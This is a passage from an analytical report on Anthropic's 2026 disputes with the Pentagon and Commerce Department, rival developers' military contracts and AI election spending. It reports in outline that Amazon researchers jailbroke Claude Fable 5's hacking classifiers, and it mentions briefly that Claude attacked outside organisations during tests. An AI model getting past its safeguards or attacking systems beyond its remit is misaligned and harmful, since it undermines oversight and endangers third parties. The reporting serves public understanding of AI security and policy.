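Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". She accepted that the word can describe turning a doorknob or pressing a gas pedal, as the majority's definition implied. But in this law it follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She would have ruled for Anthropic on that ground, so she did not consider the retaliation claim.

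In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues that Congress's statements about the law describe a different kind of threat.

Politics may not fully explain the rulings. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* notes that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, while Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson to the appeals court.

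On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's ruling.

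The full court had not acted on the petition by 20 November. Morse predicts a rehearing based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

### Whether publicity caused the punishment

The meeting of 24 February is the best evidence that refusal alone would have been enough to bring about the designation. At that meeting, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation and exclusion from the rest of the government if it did not accept a contract term. He did not ask the company to stop talking to the press. Amodei's statement therefore cannot have caused the threat, although it may have made Hegseth more determined to carry it out.

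However, the dispute had already been in the news for weeks by then. Michael's memo says that Anthropic's conduct in the press raised its risk level, which a government that cared only about the contract would not have needed to mention. Lin's point about scope also has merit. The Pentagon could have accepted Amodei's offer of an orderly handover, and banning Claude at the Treasury did nothing to secure military systems. But Hegseth had threatened a ban across the government in the private meeting, so the breadth of the punishment doesn't prove that the public statement caused it.

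Katsas's argument from timing is weaker than it first appears. Officials could easily ignore a general essay about AI in democracies, but a public account of their own demand, issued the day before a deadline they had set, was more embarrassing. They may have tolerated years of general advocacy and still punished Anthropic for publicising this dispute.

One of Lin's arguments is also open to doubt. In a court filing, the government said Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. But Hegseth's ultimatum plainly offered acceptance as a way out, and the filing looks more like a justification lawyers developed later.

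Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon work even if it had refused privately, and it might well have received the designation too. The publicity probably made the punishment harsher or more certain, but nobody can say by how much. A comparison with a developer that refused the same terms in private would settle the question, but Hegseth said that Anthropic's competitors had never raised the issue.

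Publicity also helped Anthropic in court. Lin treated its private explanations as protected speech too, but her finding of retaliation relied heavily on officials' anger at its public statements. A company punished in the same way after refusing privately would have found it much harder to prove retaliation. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, however, a company that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential is not protected, whether or not it refuses publicly.

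### What the dispute cost

Anthropic's largest figures are estimates. It told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these estimates, but Anthropic prepared them for a lawsuit and assumed that the wider bans would stand. In September Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of its stock market listing.

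The specific losses described in Lin's order are smaller. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were fearful or confused about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationship with the company.

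What happened to the $200 million agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers later argued to Lin that the government had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

Government lawyers also pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation as evidence that it had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because her temporary order had suspended most of the measures during that period. A company can also lose business it would otherwise have won while growing quickly. The growth does show that Anthropic could absorb the damage, which a smaller developer might not have survived.

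The designation could drive away customers that it did not legally cover. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to prove that none of its defence work relies on it.

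Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had also been harmed. Members had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, the associations said, and had to rebuild products that used Claude. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

On 27 February, Amodei sent employees a memo that called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement "safety theater" and much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging "straight up lies". The Information published the leaked memo on 4 March, too late to have influenced the designation, but the government's lawyers later cited it as evidence against Anthropic.

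### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic did not get the Pentagon to accept its two limits. Its refusal could keep Claude out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not other companies' models. Winning both lawsuits outright would not change this, because they concern how the government may treat a supplier, not how the military may use AI. Even if Anthropic regained the right to sell to the Pentagon, the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use". A lasting commitment on surveillance or weapons would have to come from Congress or a binding Pentagon rule.

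If Lin's ruling survives on appeal, it could help other developers criticise the government and speak about safety without fear of being blacklisted, although officials would not have to adopt their proposals. Other courts do not have to follow it, and the D.C. Circuit has already taken a different view of the same events.

Anthropic also attracted unusually broad support. The Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs supporting it from 149 former judges, former secretaries of the military services, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also supported Anthropic, a year after opposing the California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed. By mid-November the docket listed only one brief supporting the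 Pentagon, from Thayer.

This support did not necessarily extend to the two limits. A trade association has an interest in stopping the government from blacklisting suppliers over contract terms, whatever it thinks of autonomous weapons. No rival developer filed a brief in its own name in the D.C. Circuit, although the ruling could affect them all.

The refusal strengthened Anthropic's credibility. Hegseth had told the company what he would do if it refused, so it knew it was risking much more than one contract. That makes the refusal much stronger evidence of its commitment than its endorsement of SB 53, which risked far less. But the refusal is evidence of commitment only to the two limits, since Anthropic had been willing to give up most of its other restrictions. The count in Lin's order includes worried business customers but not any consumers who signed up because they admired the refusal,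 and their subscriptions would have offset part of the loss.

Anthropic regained access to the White House before either court issued a final ruling. The April talks concerned a model that the government wanted to use, so the model's capabilities probably did more to restore access than the public refusal or the private emails did. Hungary's government spared the German carmakers in Culpepper's study for a similar reason.

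## The contracts OpenAI and others signed with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. But it settled the terms privately and accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused.

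The two negotiations affected each other. Four days earlier, Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon had approached OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but the two sides were "not close to getting a deal", a source said in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic's refusal gave OpenAI bargaining power because the Pentagon needed another supplier. It also showed OpenAI the possible consequences of refusing. One source, apparently an official, acknowledged that the fight was useful for setting the tone of talks with other developers, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI's terms are therefore weak evidence of what a company can win by private negotiation alone.

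### What OpenAI said it had secured

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three "red lines":

- No mass domestic surveillance.
- No directing of autonomous weapons.
- No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems.

OpenAI said it would protect these limits with technology and staff as well as contract terms. It would run the models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. It would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring software around a model, including classifiers that check how people are using it. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. OpenAI argued that together these measures would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the lines.

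OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Judge Lin's later account partly supports this claim, since she described Anthropic's limits as written terms that the company could not enforce technically. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's deployment also had classifiers and embedded engineers. Settling the question would require the full text of both contracts.

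### What "lawful" permits

Under the published terms, the Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". Most of the limits that follow refer to existing law and policy. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause prohibits nothing where none of them requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. The directive OpenAI cited requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them.

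The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", again by reference to existing law. That left open what the Pentagon could do with data it bought from commercial brokers. AI can combine scattered records of a person's location, finances and searches into a detailed picture of their life, and Fortune (2026) called the legality of doing this on a large scale murky.

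Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to bar certain uses even if the government considered them lawful, while OpenAI's published terms give it no such right. She adds that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, so Anthropic's request was less strange than officials suggested. Restating the law in a contract also has some value, because OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's constitutional rights but could treat an illegal use as a breach of its agreement.

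OpenAI said its limits would still apply if the law changed because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They argue that "lawful" normally means lawful at the time of use, and that the sentence about weapons testing describes the Pentagon's directive but does not make following it a contractual duty. They cite a 1996 Supreme Court case about savings banks that had agreed to obey "all applicable" rules, which the Court held included rules made later.

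Their reading of the text is persuasive, but the precedents they cite prove less than they suggest. The main cases concern contracts that clashed with a later, stricter law. If Congress or the Pentagon instead loosened the rules, the Pentagon could still keep any promise it had made to follow the old ones. Tillipman notes that the contract cites the weapons directive by its date, which offers limited support for OpenAI's interpretation. The unpublished text may be clearer.

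### The amendment of 2 March

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the surveillance terms within three days. The new clause forbids the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence extends the ban to personal data that the Pentagon buys, which closes the most obvious gap. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The published changes did not affect the weapons clause.

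Altman wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out (Fortune, 2026). *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes the amendment to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter in which hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic's position. OpenAI said the Pentagon had shared its commitment throughout. Both accounts may be true, since officials had already said they did not want mass surveillance and so gave up little by agreeing to the amendment. Still, a weekend of public criticism apparently produced a clause that private talks had not.

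Tillipman sees two remaining problems. The clause begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which may leave the government to decide what counts as forbidden surveillance. The word "intentionally" could also exclude a good deal of surveillance from the ban. For example, if an analyst asked ChatGPT to look for foreign agents in purchased phone location data, and the answer also revealed the movements of hundreds of Americans, the Pentagon could say that it had not intended to monitor them.

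### Detecting a breach and responding to it

OpenAI is better placed to detect misuse than a supplier that hands over its model and doesn't monitor its use. A classifier might well recognise a request to track a named American. It would have more trouble judging why an analyst wants a summary of location records, or what the analyst does with it. Keeping a model in the cloud makes it hard to build into a drone, but the model can still propose targets that a hurried officer approves without much thought.

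A developer may not know how the military uses its tools. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told Bloomberg, when asked, that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a breach. Tillipman objects that the harm would already have happened. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek compensation later. The Pentagon made its 2025 AI deals as "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the main procurement rules. The law on contract disputes does not cover these agreements, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated, which it has not published in full.

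The treatment of Anthropic makes the threat to leave less credible. A company that withdrew its model during a war could expect at least as harsh a response, and it might not be able to withdraw. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

The Pentagon has since reduced its dependence on any one developer. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The Pentagon now has less reason to force a supplier to stay, but it also loses less if one leaves, so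 OpenAI's bargaining power was probably greatest in February.

### Whether technical safeguards are stronger than contract terms

OpenAI responds to these criticisms that it does not rely on wording alone. Tillipman agrees that the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because a filter can block a use before it happens. She also finds it ironic that the Pentagon objected to a private company constraining its use of AI, then accepted a supplier whose filters could do so. The published terms do not settle which side prevails if a filter blocks a lawful use.

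In his January strategy memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told a staff meeting he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. On that view, OpenAI can insist on its safeguards only while its models are better than those of more compliant competitors.

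Documents released in September include a version of OpenAI's contract in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. The records request covered only final documents, and nothing in the file was labelled a draft. A separate document shows that both sides signed some version of this contract amendment on 6 February, but it remains unclear whether that version included the clause.

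OpenAI's control over its filters also carries a legal risk. In September the D.C. Circuit held, in Anthropic's case, that a supplier's ability to control its product can be a supply chain risk regardless of the supplier's motive, and OpenAI's "full discretion" looks like that kind of control.

### What Google and xAI accepted

By 23 February xAI had signed for classified use under the "all lawful use" standard. Google followed on 27 April. Most of what is known about Google's terms comes from an anonymous source quoted by The Information and relayed in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official separately confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg.

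| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Limits mostly tied to existing law, with stronger surveillance terms since March | "Should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Terms not public |
| Safety filters | Company says it has full discretion | Company must help adjust them at the government's request | Terms not public |
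| Source of the terms | Extracts published by OpenAI | Press reports of a leak | Officials' statements to the press |

Google also accepted that it had no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

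If the leak is accurate, OpenAI obtained better terms than Google, at least on safety filters. This may be because the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI when Google signed, or because Google asked for less. Either way, OpenAI's safeguards did not become the standard, although it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

The Pentagon's approach could spread to other agencies. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which handles much civilian purchasing, has drafted a rule that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies.

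### How the military uses the models

Much of the known use is office work. The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in its first six months, when it ran on Google's Gemini, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform on 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff can use ChatGPT for planning, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

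Less is known about classified work, and the most serious reports concern Claude. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Tillipman cites another report that Claude was proposing targets through Maven, a military system built by the contractor Palantir. Anthropic's two limits did not forbid this if people made the final decisions. OpenAI's weapons clause would probably allow it too.

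OpenAI has sometimes taken a narrower role than its contract might permit. Axios reported that in a Pentagon competition for autonomous drone software, OpenAI bid only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets. xAI was the only frontier developer to bid without those limits.

The contracts also bring developers close to military decision-making. Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they can receive briefings on military missions and plans. The February amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that having companies assess the risks of their own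 products is a conflict of interest. But this work also gives a developer worried about safety unusually useful private access to the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company has used that access to argue for restraint.

### What the deals cost OpenAI and Google

OpenAI kept its government business and avoided the punishment Anthropic received, but it lost some customers. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300%, while Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US App Store. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so even a large increase may represent a small share of users. A group called Quit GPT planned a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters for 3 March, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*.

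The damage to OpenAI's credibility may matter more. OpenAI emphasised its red lines, but a State Department official wrote that the contract permitted "all lawful use", according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026). Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, publicly dismissed much of the published contract language as "window dressing". OpenAI quickly amended the contract, which answered one criticism but also confirmed that the first version had been inadequate.

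Google faced more opposition from its own staff. More than 560 employees published a letter hours before news of its deal broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. In June a Google director resigned over the military contracts and accused management of having "lost its moral compass" (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). In October the departures of two DeepMind researchers drew further attention to the contracts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Google kept the contract this time, although a staff revolt in 2018 had led it to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage.

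### What the public can check

OpenAI did not provide specific contract language when The Intercept (2026) asked for it in March, so voters had to rely on the extracts the company chose to publish. Agreements known as "other transactions" are exempt from disclosure on USASpending, the government's main spending website, according to Poulson, a journalist who covers military technology. HigherGov, a commercial database, has a short entry for OpenAI's agreement with no terms of use. It lists a potential value of $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the publicly announced ceiling, and a potential end date of June 2027. OpenAI's limits could lapse then unless the two sides extend them.

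The Intercept had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it published in September, six months after the dispute. The government had heavily redacted many of them. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February contains a section called "System Oversight", which might explain who can detect misuse and what happens next, but the government blacked out the entire section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, might have one.

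Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could learn from a list of military uses. It is harder to see why the Pentagon must hide whether a supplier may override its own filters, or who decides what counts as surveillance. Members of Congress could examine such terms without publishing them. In April the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, was pressing Congress for more transparency about the companies' Pentagon deals. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to require thorough verification of AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, and a few seconds of human review before an AI weapon fires. Axios wrote at the time that Congress was far from passing any such safeguards.

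## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, after private talks in which Anthropic agreed to work more closely with the government on security. The company was still fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designations in court, but it settled the export dispute without suing.

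### How the order came about

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for unrestricted public use. It gave Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations for defensive work. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

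Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

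The next day, at 1:15 p.m., officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

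Anthropic complied with the order but objected publicly the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it said the order did not meet that standard.

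Customers had no warning. Developers found that automated work had stopped partway through, and companies rushed to replace Fable with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software also lost access to it. Anthropic's other models kept working.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two powers. A 2018 export control law allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Separately, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis. But the military intelligence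 rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered Canadians as well as Russians, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. A user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer but never receives the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau had said remote use of software is not an export if the company does not hand over the underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now.

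Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's likely reply that a foreign developer could send a model vast numbers of prompts and train its own model on the answers. The essay responds that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good argument against the order, but no court has ruled on it.

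In a letter dated 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, what would persuade him to restore access, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

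### The negotiations

Anthropic first sent technical staff to Washington: Nicholas Carlini, a cybersecurity researcher; Logan Graham, who evaluates models for risks; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. By 16 June these talks had reached an impasse. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei took part in the early calls and then let others take over. Tom Brown, a co-founder who had been securing the company's computing capacity, and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, led the negotiations with the White House. Axios was told that Lutnick and Bessent helped to calm the dispute on the government's side.

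On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

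The company also had public support during the talks. More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the controls, and on 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic clearly negotiated the terms privately, because Lutnick set them out in a letter to the company after weeks of meetings. Public criticism may have made officials more eager to finish the talks, but the timing does not establish whether it did.

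### What Anthropic agreed to do

Lutnick listed three undertakings in his letter of 30 June, according to Reuters, which saw the letter (*Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Jerusalem Post). Anthropic described its plans in more detail the same day. The table roughly matches the items on the two lists.

| Undertaking in Lutnick's letter | Related plans that Anthropic announced |
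|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address the models' security risks | Investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and let the government test the new safeguards |
| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give officials earlier access to the most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, and provide computing power for government research |
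| Tell the government about malicious activity | Report significant misuse, share threat reports before publishing them, and join a government clearinghouse for software flaws |

Anthropic did not say which of its plans it had promised Lutnick and which it had offered on its own. Some of the plans continued earlier work with the government.

The company also began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, weaker models could do the same things as the model Amazon jailbroke, so Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have made the June order harder to justify, although Anthropic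 supplied both the draft and the tests.

Commerce kept the power to restore the controls. At the end of the letter, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to do so "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm points out that he set no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Its lawyers had represented Legion in the lawsuit, but the wording they quote supports their reading.

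The best evidence that Anthropic has kept its word is Lutnick's remark in a 1 September interview, "They've done what we asked," reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He did not say what Anthropic had done, and outsiders cannot check its compliance with terms they have not seen in full. The third undertaking is especially unclear because the quoted wording leaves open whether "malicious activity" includes what a model does on its own, such as Claude's attacks on outside organisations during tests, or only what its users do with it.

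### A security dispute or political pressure

Officials were worried about Anthropic's models before Amazon found the jailbreak. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to the version of Mythos released in April. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials threatened export controls over this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although a source close to Anthropic said it had withdrawn access without needing the threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

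The warning about Fable 5 also came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it is hard to explain as a political attack. The government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although OpenAI had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic did.

The jailbreak seems to have exposed little that was new. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Commerce's review of Fable had found no significant concerns. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the centre that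 Anthropic says endorsed its safeguards.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's findings in a blog post and hired an outside expert they considered a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A White House official denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

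The government made a request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. This difference is less damning because OpenAI had not yet released its model, and it agreed to the request, whereas Amodei reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the problem.

The evidence fits the view that officials had a real security worry and responded more harshly because they already distrusted Anthropic. The worry explains why they acted and why they also restricted OpenAI, but not the 90-minute deadline or a worldwide ban over something other models could already do. The new classifier gave both sides a reason to end the dispute, but it cannot have removed much danger if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak allowed only routine defensive work.

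There is no good evidence that Anthropic's public advocacy caused the order, but its warnings about Mythos gave officials an argument for it. Kahn quotes an official who told Politico that a company could not say its product might destroy the world and "not expect the government to be involved".

### Settling compared with suing

Anthropic got the export order lifted in 18 days. In the Pentagon dispute, it won a temporary order from Judge Lin 17 days after suing, so a court can act about as quickly in an emergency. But Lin decided the main claims only after 171 days, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule against the company on the other designation. If the judge had refused temporary relief, a lawsuit over the export order could have left both models offline for months.

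Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed those plans. The risk that officials would shut its models down again could also have obstructed them.

The settlement left open whether the export order was legal. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. The government can therefore still use the same legal theory against other developers. Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process for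 sharing models early.

Anthropic made its undertakings to the government, so they are not a durable commitment, and they do not bind other developers. Anthropic said such rules should be law and apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI also objected to the case-by-case approach, and Altman said he disliked "the government picking the customers". The settlement gave neither company the general rules it wanted.

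The public learned of the government's terms mainly from letters that journalists obtained. Bloomberg published the first letter four days after Lutnick sent it, Semafor and Axios reported the second, and Reuters saw the third. Lutnick and Anthropic announced the final settlement, but Anthropic's post described the company's own plans and did not reproduce the letter. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that applied to everyone.

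## Election and lobbying money in 2026

AI developers and their investors had a stake in the November 2026 congressional elections because the new Congress could decide whether to override the state safety laws. Two networks of political groups campaigned with opposing aims. Public First Action, which received $40 million from Anthropic, supports stronger AI safeguards. Leading the Future wants lighter regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

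### Who pays and what they must disclose

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. By April the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

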